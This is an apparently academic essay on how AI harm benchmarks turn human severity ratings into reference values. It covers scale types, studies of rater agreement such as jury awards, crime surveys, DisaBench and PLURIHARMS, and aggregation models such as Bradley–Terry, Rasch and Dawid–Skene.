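It would be unfair to mark a model wrong for imagining a different victim than the raters did. A model that replies "30 if he has savings, 80 if he loses his home" may have understood the item better than one that returns the gold label. Designers could also ask for an average over the situations the text allows. If four victims in five have savings, the average is 40, although neither kind of victim suffers a harm of 40. To calculate it, designers must know how common each situation is and assume that the numbers 30 and 80 do more than rank the two harms.

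### How relabelling changes the score

Even if every item is fully described and all harms have a definite order, a benchmark can go wrong by treating their ranks as measures of how far apart they are. Suppose three harms have reference severities of 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the worst. Model X answers 2, 2, 3 and model Y answers 1, 2, 2. Each model is off by one level on one item, so they have the same total error.

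Renaming the top level "10" changes neither the order of the levels nor either model's judgement of any harm.

| | Mild harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, top level called 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Model X | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reference, top level called 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | |
| Model X | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Model Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

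Model Y now looks eight times as bad as model X. If only the order of the levels is real, both sets of labels are equally legitimate, and the average error depends partly on which set the designers chose. Relabelling moved the gold label when we squared the ten ratings of the messages case, and here it creates a gap between two models that had tied.

A score that uses only the order avoids this. Each model orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, whatever number we give the top level. It may well be more dangerous to underrate a severe harm than to overrate a mild one, which would make model Y's mistake the more serious. Designers can give such mistakes extra weight, but that weight expresses a judgement about how bad different errors are, and they should defend that judgement openly instead of hiding it in the number 10.

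Broad levels don't avoid the small-improvement argument either, though they seem to because two harms at level 2 needn't be equally bad. If every harm at level 3 is supposed to be worse than every harm at level 2, the designers have to decide which humiliations and which thefts belong at each level. If small changes never settle how harms near the boundary compare, then at some point an extra witness or a few more stolen coins will move a harm up to level 3, ranking it above a level 2 harm that it isn't worse than.

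An average error makes more sense on an interval scale, where the gaps between numbers represent the sizes of differences in severity. We could still rename 1, 2 and 3 as 10, 20 and 30, but this would multiply both models' errors by ten and leave them tied. We couldn't rename only the top level, because that would misstate how far it is from the level below.

To test whether severity ratings form such a scale, researchers could ask raters to compare the gaps between harms, such as whether the step from losing a day's wages to losing a week's is bigger than the step from a week's to a month's. A slider with evenly spaced marks isn't enough, because people will fill in numbers whether or not the spacing means anything to them. The raters' comparisons also have to be consistent with each other. If the gap from harm A to harm B matches the gap from D to E, and the gap from B to C matches that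 from E to F, then the gap from A to C should match that from D to F. If the answers pass such tests across many harms, researchers have a reason for the spacing that doesn't depend on the labels they started with.

Choices under risk would provide another check. Suppose a woman doesn't mind whether she suffers harm B for certain or tosses a coin between a milder harm A and a worse harm C. This suggests that B is halfway between A and C in severity for her, unless she dislikes gambling. If her choices, her direct comparisons of gaps and a scale built from many paired comparisons all gave roughly the same spacing, the spacing would be hard to dismiss as a product of one method.

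Money has exact units, but it can't replace these tests. Losing the second half of a month's wages may do far more harm than losing the first half if the second half was needed for rent.

Even excellent results would only show how people's judgements are spaced. A realist would still need a reason to think that the judgements match the real severities. The tests also require people to compare every gap in severity with every other, and people may be unable to compare the gap between two thefts with the gap between a theft and a humiliation. Researchers might therefore find a good interval scale for thefts from the same victim but not one that also includes the diary.

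## How far do people agree about severity, and why do they differ?

In many American lawsuits, a jury has to express how badly a company behaved as a sum of money. If a company's reckless conduct injured a customer, the jury can award punitive damages, which the company pays as punishment on top of compensation. By the 1990s, critics were comparing these awards to a lottery. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) investigated why the awards varied so much. Jurors might disagree about how bad the conduct was, or they might agree about that but not know how to convert it into dollars.

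The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and wrote ten short cases in which a customer sues a firm over an injury. They made the firm medium-sized or large, and in four cases they also varied the seriousness of the injury, which gave 28 versions. Everyone read one version of each case and was told to assume that the firm already owed $200,000 in compensation. Some people rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and others rated how much it deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The rest named a sum in dollars. Exxon, which was appealing against a $5 billion punitive award at the time, paid for the study.

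In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, a companion article for lawyers, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) compared groups of respondents, such as men and women. They averaged each group's punishment ratings for each version, then correlated the averages between pairs of groups. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between men and women was .97, and the median across pairs of groups was .99. Women wanted slightly harsher punishment, by about a third of a point, but ranked the cases in almost the same order.

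This doesn't show how well individuals agree, because averaging removes most of the differences within a group. Suppose that half the men and half the women cared only about whether the firm knew of the danger, and the rest cared only about the injury. The averages for men and women would match almost perfectly, but two people might rank the cases quite differently. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that individuals within each group varied considerably.

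The researchers simulated juries to see how much a verdict depends on who happens to sit on the jury. For each version, a computer drew twelve people's answers at random and took the median as the verdict. It then repeated this with fresh draws, and the researchers correlated the two sets of 28 verdicts. Unlike real juries, the simulated juries could not deliberate.

| What the jurors gave | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
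|---|---|---|
| Outrage rating, 0 to 6 | .87 | .95 |
| Punishment rating, 0 to 6 | .89 | .97 |
| Award in dollars | .42 | .80 |

For the version with the highest punishment ratings, 95% of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. The juries' dollar awards were so erratic that twelve punishment ratings predicted the whole sample's typical award better than twelve awards did.

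### Why the dollars scatter

Dollars form what psychologists call a magnitude scale, which starts at zero and has no upper limit. When psychologists ask people to rate loudness on such a scale, they usually set a comparison point, called a modulus, for instance by telling everyone that a certain sound counts as 5. Without a modulus, each listener chooses their own unit. One may rate a sound 200 and a louder one 500, while another rates them 10 and 25. Both judged the second sound two and a half times as loud as the first, but their ratings of the first differ by 190.

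Nobody tells jurors how bad a firm's conduct must be to warrant a million dollars. Two jurors may agree that one firm behaved three times as badly as another, yet one awards $100,000 and $300,000 while the other awards $2 million and $6 million. Because jurors use different dollar scales, a different jury would award a different amount even if everyone agreed about how badly the firms behaved.

If a juror's award is her private unit *k* multiplied by the badness *x* of the conduct, then log(*kx*) = log *k* + log *x*, so on a log scale her unit adds the same constant to every case. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that the logarithms of real punitive awards were fairly predictable from the facts of the case. Sunstein and colleagues accept this, but point out that defendants have to pay in dollars.

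A scale from 0 to 6 with a verbal description at each end gives people roughly the same unit. A few examples can do something similar when people judge severity in money. Michael Saks and colleagues ran an experiment on awards for pain and suffering, and the awards varied much less when people learned the average award for that kind of injury or read about four similar cases. But examples can also pull everyone towards a bad standard, so less variation doesn't show that the awards are fairer.

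Seeing other cases affects bounded ratings too. Everyone in the Texas study rated one case alone, from a separate envelope, before opening a booklet with the other nine. People tended to rate the lone case towards the middle of the scale. When they saw cases together, they tended to rate serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder. The effect was modest compared with the scatter in dollar amounts, but it can make tests of AI unfair. If raters see a hundred items in a row and a model sees each item alone, they are doing different tasks, and the model may lose points for rating towards the middle, as people do when they see one case alone.

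The Texas participants rated conduct and deserved punishment, not how bad the harm was, so the .99 isn't proof that people agree about severity. When the researchers made the injury worse, the outrage ratings didn't change, but punishment ratings rose slightly and the average award rose from $727,599 to $1,171,251. Making the firm larger nearly doubled the average award without affecting either rating. So a benchmark that uses outrage ratings could miss a difference in harm that people clearly care about when they answer another question.

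### Crimes and online content

Criminologists have asked people about the seriousness of crimes since at least the 1960s. For *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang had judges, police officers and students rate a long list of offences, and the raters broadly agreed on their relative seriousness. In a national survey that Wolfgang later led in the United States, respondents counted the theft of a bicycle from the street as 10 and rated other crimes in proportion. This reference value, called a modulus, gave them the common unit that the Texan jurors lacked.

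In a 2007 paper, Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban reported asking people to rank short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment the offender deserved. People agreed almost completely about a core of wrongs that included physical attacks, theft and fraud, but agreed less about other crimes, such as those involving drugs and prostitution. Robinson and Kurzban thought the core reflected intuitions that people share across very different backgrounds.

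Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman objected in 2010 that such descriptions leave out what people disagree about. Almost everyone condemns a man who takes something he knows belongs to someone else. People disagree much more about whether a battered wife who shot her sleeping husband was defending herself, or whether a woman who said no but didn't struggle had consented. Their cultural outlook influences how they see the facts in such cases. On this view, people rank crimes consistently because the researchers have already decided which crime took place.

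People could have ranked even the simplified crimes differently, so the objection doesn't refute the finding, but it does limit what we can infer from it. Benchmark items usually simplify in the same way. In an item that reads "a man stole his brother's car", the word "stole" tells raters that it was theft, which the brothers and their neighbours might have disputed for a year. Raters will therefore agree more about the item than they would have about the event itself.

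These studies also measured something broader than harm, since an attempted murder that leaves the victim unhurt can be a very serious crime.

In 2021, Jialun Aaron Jiang, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues published a survey in *PLOS ONE* of how severe 1,696 internet users in eight countries considered different kinds of harmful online content. In every country, perceived severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest kinds to the worst, but users in different countries differed significantly over which kinds were worse. The near-perfect agreement in Texas was between groups within one county, so it gives little reason to expect the same between countries. The exponential rise suggests that evenly spaced severity levels would understate how far apart people think the worst harms are.

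### The same order at different levels

People can rank harms almost identically and still give very different ratings. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a test of harms that AI systems do to disabled people, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Four raters, who between them had experience of several kinds of disability, rated 175 prompts in twelve categories for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their rankings of the categories correlated at .99, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

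Any one of the four raters would be enough to rank the categories, but the ratings themselves depend heavily on who gives them. If a company blocked every prompt rated 3 or higher, it would block most prompts using one rater's scores and allow most using another's.

The .99 compares averages over at least ten prompts per category, which hides disagreements about single prompts, as averaging did for the groups in Texas. On single prompts, agreement was .63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was lower, between .43 and .56, when raters separately judged how quickly someone would have to respond, how serious the legal consequences were and how much a person would suffer. The test's authors were among the raters, and people who have spent months defining categories together probably agree about them more than strangers would.

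Kim and colleagues also report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that rater's own disability experience. This is hard to reconcile with the .99 agreement, because four people who rank the categories almost identically have almost the same categories at the top.

The raters agreed much less when they had to label AI responses as harmful or safe. Two raters judged each of 525 responses and gave the same label to 73% of them. Because most responses were safe, two people labelling at random at similar rates would have agreed on about 60%. Kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, averaged only .31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Kappa was .09 for responses that might be pitying or glorifying, and .18 for those that might ignore a disability where it mattered. Physical dangers such as the hot pan are easy to call harmful, but disabled people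 themselves disagree about when sympathy becomes pity.

### Splitting a rating into parts

A simple model helps us distinguish these kinds of disagreement. It treats the rating that a rater *r* gives to an item *i* as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + rater's strictness + rater-by-item difference + error

The item part is how far an item's average rating across all raters lies above or below the overall mean. Strictness is how far a rater's average rating lies above or below that same mean. The rater-by-item difference is a rater's lasting tendency to judge a particular item more or less severe than the item part and the rater's strictness would predict. Error covers whatever would change if the rater rated the item again, such as the effect of a slip of the mouse or a bad mood.

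Suppose that Ana and Ben rate three harms from 0 to 100.

| | Insult | Burglary | Stalking | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Mean | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

The overall mean is 60. Stalking averages 30 points above that, burglary is at the mean and the insult is 30 points below. Ana's strictness is −10 and Ben's is +10. We would therefore expect Ana to rate burglary 50 and stalking 80, but she gave 40 and 90. She is 10 points below her expected rating for burglary and 10 above it for stalking, and Ben shows the reverse. Although they gave stalking the same rating, Ana rated it higher relative to her usual ratings than Ben did relative to his.

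She may have rated stalking so high because a man once followed her home for weeks, in which case she would probably rate it high again. Or she may have moved the slider carelessly. We can't tell which from one rating. If she rates the harms again a month later and gives 40 and 90 once more, we have some reason to think the difference is lasting. If she gives 51 and 79, it was mostly error. When every rater rates every item twice, researchers can estimate the variance of the errors by squaring the difference between the two ratings in each pair, averaging the squares and dividing by two. The rest of the unexplained variation comes from the rater-by-item differences.

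If everyone rates every item only once, researchers can separate differences between items from differences in raters' strictness, but they can't separate rater-by-item differences from error. If different people rate each item, strictness is mixed in too, so a harm can look severe because strict people happened to rate it. Crowdsourced datasets often have this second design.

Even repeated ratings can mismeasure a rater's error. A rater who remembers answering 90 may just repeat it, which makes her errors look too small. If she thinks the case over and changes her mind for a good reason, the model counts the change as error. The sum also requires an interval scale, but a slider limits how high or low a rating can go. We would have expected Ben to rate stalking 100, so a stricter rater could not have rated it any higher.

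In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein call differences in strictness "level noise" and rater-by-item differences "pattern noise". The word "noise" suits differences between judges' sentences for the same crime, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge he gets. It suits differences in severity ratings less well. If Ana rates stalking high because she understands what it does to people, treating her rating as noise discards the best-informed rating in the table. We can use the model to separate these kinds of difference, but not to determine which differences are mistakes.

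### A hundred raters and 150 prompts

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to study such differences. One hundred people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate reply to each prompt. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked 100. The raters were therefore judging how harmful it would be to answer a request, which differs from how severe a harm is once it has happened.

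Li and colleagues wanted prompts that would divide people, so they had an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, write eleven variants of each of 5,692 existing prompts, with intended harm levels from 0.0 to 1.0. In a series about guns, the mildest variant is a request for the legal steps to buy one. The variant at 0.5 is a question about how private sales with no questions asked work and whether they are really untraceable, and the variant at 1.0 is a request for a guide to smuggling. An algorithm then chose 150 of the more than 62,000 variants, with a varied mix of topics and 64% at levels 0.4 to 0.6. The benchmark therefore can't show how often people disagree about the requests AI systems ordinarily receive.

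The intended levels predicted people's average ratings moderately well, with a rank correlation of .59. Raters disagreed most at intended levels between 0.4 and 0.8. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. A nurse, a novelist or someone in danger could ask this question.

Part of this pattern comes from the scale. When the mean rating is 50, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, can be as high as 50, if half the raters answer 0 and half answer 100. When the mean is 10, it can't exceed 30. People who agree that a prompt is almost harmless therefore can't differ much in their ratings, whatever their values. But these are only upper limits, and a hundred raters with a mean of 50 could all have answered 50.

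Li and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from features of the prompts. Two AI systems had labelled each prompt with the actions, effects and human values it involved. These features, together with the intended harm level, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or criminal activity tended to get higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harm tended to get lower ones. The raters seem to have given more weight to immediate physical dangers than to less visible harms.

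Raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues asked about education, politics, religion and other demographics, and summarised several psychological questionnaires as three general outlooks. People who had met more abuse online, or who used social media more, gave higher ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Race, religion and income didn't make a significant difference by themselves. When the researchers included combinations of traits, the explained share rose to 6.9%.

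Neither the 2.3% nor the 27.3% measures a whole part of the model above, so they don't show that the prompt matters about twelve times as much as the person. The 2.3% includes only what a short list of traits could predict. If two liberal women with the same degree and the same online habits differed by 30 points on every prompt, that gap would count as a difference in strictness, but none of it would show up in the 2.3%. The 27.3% leaves out anything about a prompt that the AI labels missed.

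Because everyone rated every prompt, the data could show how much of the variation came from differences between prompts and how much from some raters being stricter than others. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so the data couldn't separate error from lasting differences in how raters judge particular prompts. Some of those differences do seem to be lasting. For example, raters' race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each slightly affected how much weight they gave to harm to children, which careless clicking wouldn't explain.

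### Can a model learn one person's ratings?

Li and colleagues next tested how well AI models could predict the ratings. They set aside 50 prompts and used the other 100 as examples. Errors here run from 0 to 1, so an average error of .25 equals 25 points on the slider.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error |
|---|---|
| No examples | .263 |
| 100 prompts with everyone's mean ratings | .254 |
| A written summary of one rater's values, based on her ratings | .233 |
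| 100 prompts with one rater's own ratings | .196 |

Compared with no examples, mean ratings hardly reduced GPT-4.1's error (.254), while a rater's own answers reduced it by about a quarter (to .196). The researchers label the .254 "aggregated" in the benchmark's results table and explain that the model was fitted to mean ratings, but this leaves open whether they compared its predictions with the mean ratings or with each person's own. If they used the means, .254 and .196 are distances from different targets, and the difference between them doesn't measure what the model gained by knowing the rater.

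Li and colleagues probably scored the aggregated predictions against individuals' ratings too, unless "random" meant something other than evenly spread guesses. If so, the drop from .254 to .196 is a real gain of about six points. The evidence is the error for random guessing, .386. If the true rating is *t* on a scale from 0 to 1, a guess that is equally likely to land anywhere misses by *t*²/2 + (1 − *t*)²/2 on average. This is .25 when *t* is in the middle and .5 when it is at either end. An average miss of .386 requires ratings that are mostly far from the middle, at around 13 or 87 on the slider. Individuals often give such ratings, but the average of a hundred people who disagree about a borderline prompt usually lies closer to the middle.

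Li and colleagues think personalised models did better because they learned how each person weighs different features of harm. Some of the gain could instead come from learning how strict each rater is. From a hundred of Ben's ratings, for example, a model could learn that he rates everything high. To check, we could take the predictions the model made from the mean ratings, shift them by each rater's strictness, and see how much of the six-point gain remained.

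GPT-5 did about as well when given a rater's own answers, with an error of .195. The remaining error of nearly 20 points may be mostly inconsistency in the raters, which no model could predict, or a hundred examples may be too few to show how a person thinks about an unfamiliar kind of harm. Asking the same people to rate the prompts again would help show which explanation is right.

### What were the raters judging?

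Whether people agree also depends on what we ask them about the same case. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, collected human answers to 100 everyday dilemmas to study whether AI models treat demographic groups fairly. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students, and can report him or stay silent. Three raters said which option would be better for the person described (in this case, the friend) and which they would choose themselves.

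Raters agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit, with a kappa of .92. Staying silent about a bully, for example, obviously benefits the bully. They agreed much less about what to do, with a kappa of .32. Two raters made the same choice in about two-thirds of the dilemmas, compared with the half expected from coin tosses.

The dilemmas were described briefly, but missing information about the consequences doesn't seem to have caused most of the disagreement. When the raters chose again after reading a consequence of each option, kappa rose only to .36. In the bullying case, for example, they learned that silence would lead to worse bullying and the teacher losing her job, while reporting would end the friendship. This evidence is limited, because there were only three raters and a sentence or two about the future still left them much to imagine.

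Agreement about severity probably falls between the levels for the two questions. Raters have to work out what happened to the victim, and they may agree on that as readily as people did about the bully's interests. They then have to decide how much each part of it matters, and they may disagree about that as much as people did about what to do. A single severity score combines both steps, so it can't show which one two raters disagreed on.

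Raters' own comments can help explain why they differ. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments from a study in which 637 people rated AI-generated images for harmfulness. Participants could see the prompt behind each image, and the researchers had chosen many prompts likely to produce offensive or disturbing images. About one rating in six came with a comment. A third of participants never wrote any, so the comments overrepresent people who like to explain themselves.

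Many comments described feelings, most often fear, which had 233 mentions and came up even for images that raters considered harmless. A picture of red paint frightened people who took it for blood, a disagreement about what the picture showed and not about how bad blood is. Other comments were about image quality. One rater took a badly drawn face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a distorted face in a different image as harmless. The task's instructions didn't mention image quality, so a technical fault could change a harm rating without anyone noticing.

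Raters also seemed to pay less attention to other concerns, such as stereotypes, when an image contained nudity. If one person rates an image as very harmful because a woman is naked, and another gives it the same rating because it demeans her profession, they would count as agreeing.

Participants rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men's ratings averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. The question "how harmful is this?" doesn't specify whose reaction counts, so some of the spread in an ordinary dataset may come from raters interpreting it differently. Wang and colleagues write that people were more consistent when rating for themselves. But their scores were .57 for self and .66 for others, which suggests the opposite if higher scores mean more agreement, as they do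 in the method they cite.

Seeing their own group in the images doesn't explain why the raters in Wang and colleagues' study answered as they did. Many of the images showed women in sexual or demeaning ways, which might have led women to give higher ratings. But removing the 350 sexual and gender-related images barely changed the difference between men and women in how far ratings for others exceeded ratings for themselves. Removing images about race and nationality made just as little difference to the corresponding gap between white and non-white participants. The study doesn't establish what does explain the raters' answers.

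The clearest misunderstanding was about what to rate. The instructions told raters to concentrate on the image, but many also judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Because there was only one slider, a rater with this view had to choose between a low score for the image and a high one for the prompt, and she could seem to disagree with raters who shared her view of both.

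## Can many people's ratings be turned into a reference value?

Even if all the raters understood the question and judged the harm itself, the benchmark's designers still have to turn many ratings into one number. The simplest method is to count or average the ratings. More ambitious methods also estimate how strict or reliable each rater is, but they need stronger assumptions.

### Majority, mean and median

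For a yes-or-no question such as "Is this harm severe?", designers can use the majority's answer. The Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 when this works well. If each rater is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 raters and about 98% with 101. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, still independently, the majority of 101 raters is wrong about 98% of the time.

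Averaging slider ratings has a similar effect. Suppose a harm has a correct severity, and each rater's answer misses it by a random error that averages out to zero. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of *n* ratings typically misses by σ/√*n*. If σ is 20 points, the typical error is about 10 points with four raters and about 2 with a hundred.

People who grew up in the same country and read the same news tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are rarely independent. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

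σ² × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ)

If raters' errors have a correlation of .2, the average of a hundred ratings is typically off by about 9 points, instead of the 2 points expected with independent errors, and even a million ratings would do little better. Shared bias remains because averaging only reduces the errors that differ between raters. If everyone underrates the suffering of chickens by 30 points, a bigger sample still gives a value 30 points too low, but with a smaller margin of error.

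Divided values cause a different problem, which adding raters doesn't solve. In the case of the man who reads his partner's messages, the lower five ratings average 30 and the upper five average 80. If the two groups care about different things, we can't treat their ratings as errors scattered around a correct value of 55.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to one extreme answer, but it can be unstable when raters split into two groups. In the messages case, an eleventh rater who answered 30 would move the median from 55 to 40, and one who answered 80 would move it to 70. Either answer would move the mean by only about two points.

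### Comparing harms in pairs

Designers can avoid some of the trouble with sliders by asking which of two harms is worse. A strict rater and a lenient one can both answer that a burglary is worse than an insult, whatever numbers they would have given. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns many such answers into a scale. It gives harm A a score *a* and harm B a score *b*, so that the probability that a rater judges A to be worse is

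1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

If the scores are equal, this is one half. If 80% of raters judge A worse, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and *a* − *b* is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. The zero is therefore arbitrary, so the scores don't form a ratio scale.

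The distances can be misleading because they come from how often people disagree. Nearly everyone would say that reading an employee's diary aloud to 31 colleagues is worse than reading it to 30. If 99% say so, the gap is about 4.6, more than three times the gap between A and B, although the extra listener adds little harm. If everyone says so, no finite gap is large enough to fit their answers. The model measures how reliably people can tell two harms apart, which may have little to do with how much worse one is than the other.

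The model also makes testable predictions. If 80% judge A worse than B, and 80% judge B worse than C, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so about 94% should judge A worse than C. If only 70% do, no set of scores fits all three results. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual fitting method then finds the closest approximation the model allows, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. The scores then depend partly on which pairs the designers chose to ask about.

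*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what the model learns when people's answers depend on something missing from the data, such as who is answering. It proves that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank items by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an item wins against the others. A well-known voting rule is based on the same count.

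Suppose ten raters rank three harms by severity: a burglary, a man reading his partner's messages, and a friend passing on a secret. Six rank them in that order, with the burglary as the worst. The other four care most about betrayal, so they put the messages first, the secret second and the burglary last.

| | Worse than the burglary | Worse than the messages | Worse than the secret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
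| Burglary | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Messages | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Secret | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The model ranks the messages as worse than the burglary, although 60% of the raters think the opposite. If the designers dropped the secret from the benchmark, the burglary would rank first. So whether one harm counts as worse than another can depend on whether the dataset includes a third harm.

The six raters could also get the ranking they want by lying. If they claimed the secret was worse than the messages, the messages would win only 40% of their comparisons and the burglary would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters generally have this incentive to misreport, at least if they care what a model learns from them.

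Averaging ratings can give a different order again. Suppose six raters give the burglary 50 and the messages 45, while four give them 50 and 90. Most raters think the burglary is worse, but the messages have the higher mean, 63 against 50. The comparisons don't measure how strongly the four feel. The mean reflects this, but using it requires assuming that a 40-point gap on one person's slider equals eight 5-point gaps on another's.

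Forcing people to choose between two items can also hide that they find them hard to tell apart. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) describes research on honour-based abuse in which judges compared the levels of abuse in different wards. Judges in earlier studies had reported fatigue and difficulty when two wards were similar, so the researchers developed a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties.

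A tie may still misrepresent why someone can't choose. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict. A person may hesitate because she has no reason to prefer either option, as when a runaway trolley could spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or because she has powerful reasons on both sides, as when she must choose between her mother and a thousand strangers. The standard model treats both kinds of hesitation as random noise between two decisive answers. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Letting raters report indecision about severity would also help separate harms they find equally bad from harms they may be unable to rank at all, like the diary and the stolen wages.

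Researchers have applied the model to moral questions. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) used 8,092 comparisons to score eight types of patient who might receive a kidney. It connects this method with a tradition that treats votes as evidence of an underlying truth, but it also describes the scores as the value participants place on giving each type of patient a kidney. The second description is safer, because the model would fit just as well if all the participants shared the same prejudice.

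### Adjusting for strict raters

Faceted Rasch measurement uses ratings to estimate both the severity of each item and the strictness of each rater. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used it to build a scale that runs from support for an identity group, through neutral speech, to calls for genocide. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and recruited 11,143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate them. They asked ten questions about each comment, such as how insulting it was and whether it called for violence, rather than only whether it was hate speech.

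The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose one label, *k*, over the label just below it:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the comment's position on the scale, and δ is how hard it is for a comment to get a high label on the question. The question about genocide has a higher δ than the one about insult. α is the rater's reluctance to give high labels, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching that particular label. Kennedy and colleagues call α the rater's "severity", but a rater with a high α is lenient towards the comments.

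Suppose θ is 1, while δ and τₖ are 0. If Ben's α is −1, the logarithm of his odds is 2, so when he picks one of the two labels, he picks the higher one about 88% of the time. If Ana's α is 1, she picks it half the time. They will often disagree, but the model predicts this and can infer the same θ from both raters' labels. Kennedy and colleagues therefore want each rater to apply the questions consistently, but don't require raters to agree with one another.

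To tell a rater's strictness apart from a comment's hatefulness, the researchers need raters who have judged some of the same comments. Each rater labelled 20 ordinary comments, some of which other raters also labelled, and six from a shared reference set. These overlaps linked all the raters in a single network.

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comment scores, so very little of the variation between scores comes from imprecise estimation. But the model treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as independent evidence. If a rater misses the sarcasm in a comment, all ten answers may be wrong for the same reason, so the 94% may be too high. Kennedy and colleagues also warn that reliable ratings can be biased, because raters may agree on the same biased assessment.

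The correction for strictness works only if a rater is equally strict about everything. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the same data by estimating raters' strictness separately for comments that targeted Black people and comments that targeted white people. After adjusting for how hateful the comments were, the median Black rater's odds of choosing a higher label were 1.42 times as large when the target was Black as when the target was white, compared with 0.97 times for the median white rater. Raters within each group varied widely, and most showed no statistically significant difference, though each had labelled only a few relevant comments.

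Researchers can add these differences to the model, but must then decide which group's standard to use for the final score. Sachdeva and colleagues decline to call the differences bias because they think there may be no ground truth for the raters to deviate from.

The method also assumes that raters place the comments on the same scale, though they differ in strictness. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Ten people labelled 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The strictest labelled 1,575 as racist and the most lenient 379. A model that allowed groups of raters to have different scales of how severe the racism was found two groups, of six and four raters, whose scales correlated at .60. The groups disagreed most about comments that mixed political opinion with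 possible hostility.

Ten raters are too few to show how many such scales exist in a population, and the model forced each rater into exactly one group. But even these ten, who had similar social backgrounds, seemed to differ in more than strictness. A Rasch score for one of the disputed comments could be a compromise between two orderings, much as 55 is a compromise between 30 and 80.

### Estimating who is right

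Some methods go further and assume that every item has a true answer, which they estimate along with how often each rater gets it right. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a Bayesian version to more than 250,000 annotations of tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles by nearly 700 people. Raters judged whether a text expressed values such as care, fairness or loyalty, not how severe a harm was. For example, "Our troops deserve our loyalty" expresses a moral value but doesn't describe a harm whose severity could be rated.

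Skorski and Landowska's model, a variant of one known as Dawid–Skene, estimates how often each rater says yes when the true answer is yes, and how often she says yes when it is no. It uses these rates to weigh her answers. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to begin with. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says that a text expresses care, and two who are right 60% of the time say that it doesn't. The odds in favour of care are

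(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

The model therefore gives an 80% probability that the text expresses care, although two of the three raters said no.

The model has no correct answers to check ratings against, so it estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement. It gives more weight to raters who often agree with other apparently reliable raters. If most raters miss the same thing, the few who notice it will look unreliable, and the model will give their ratings less weight.

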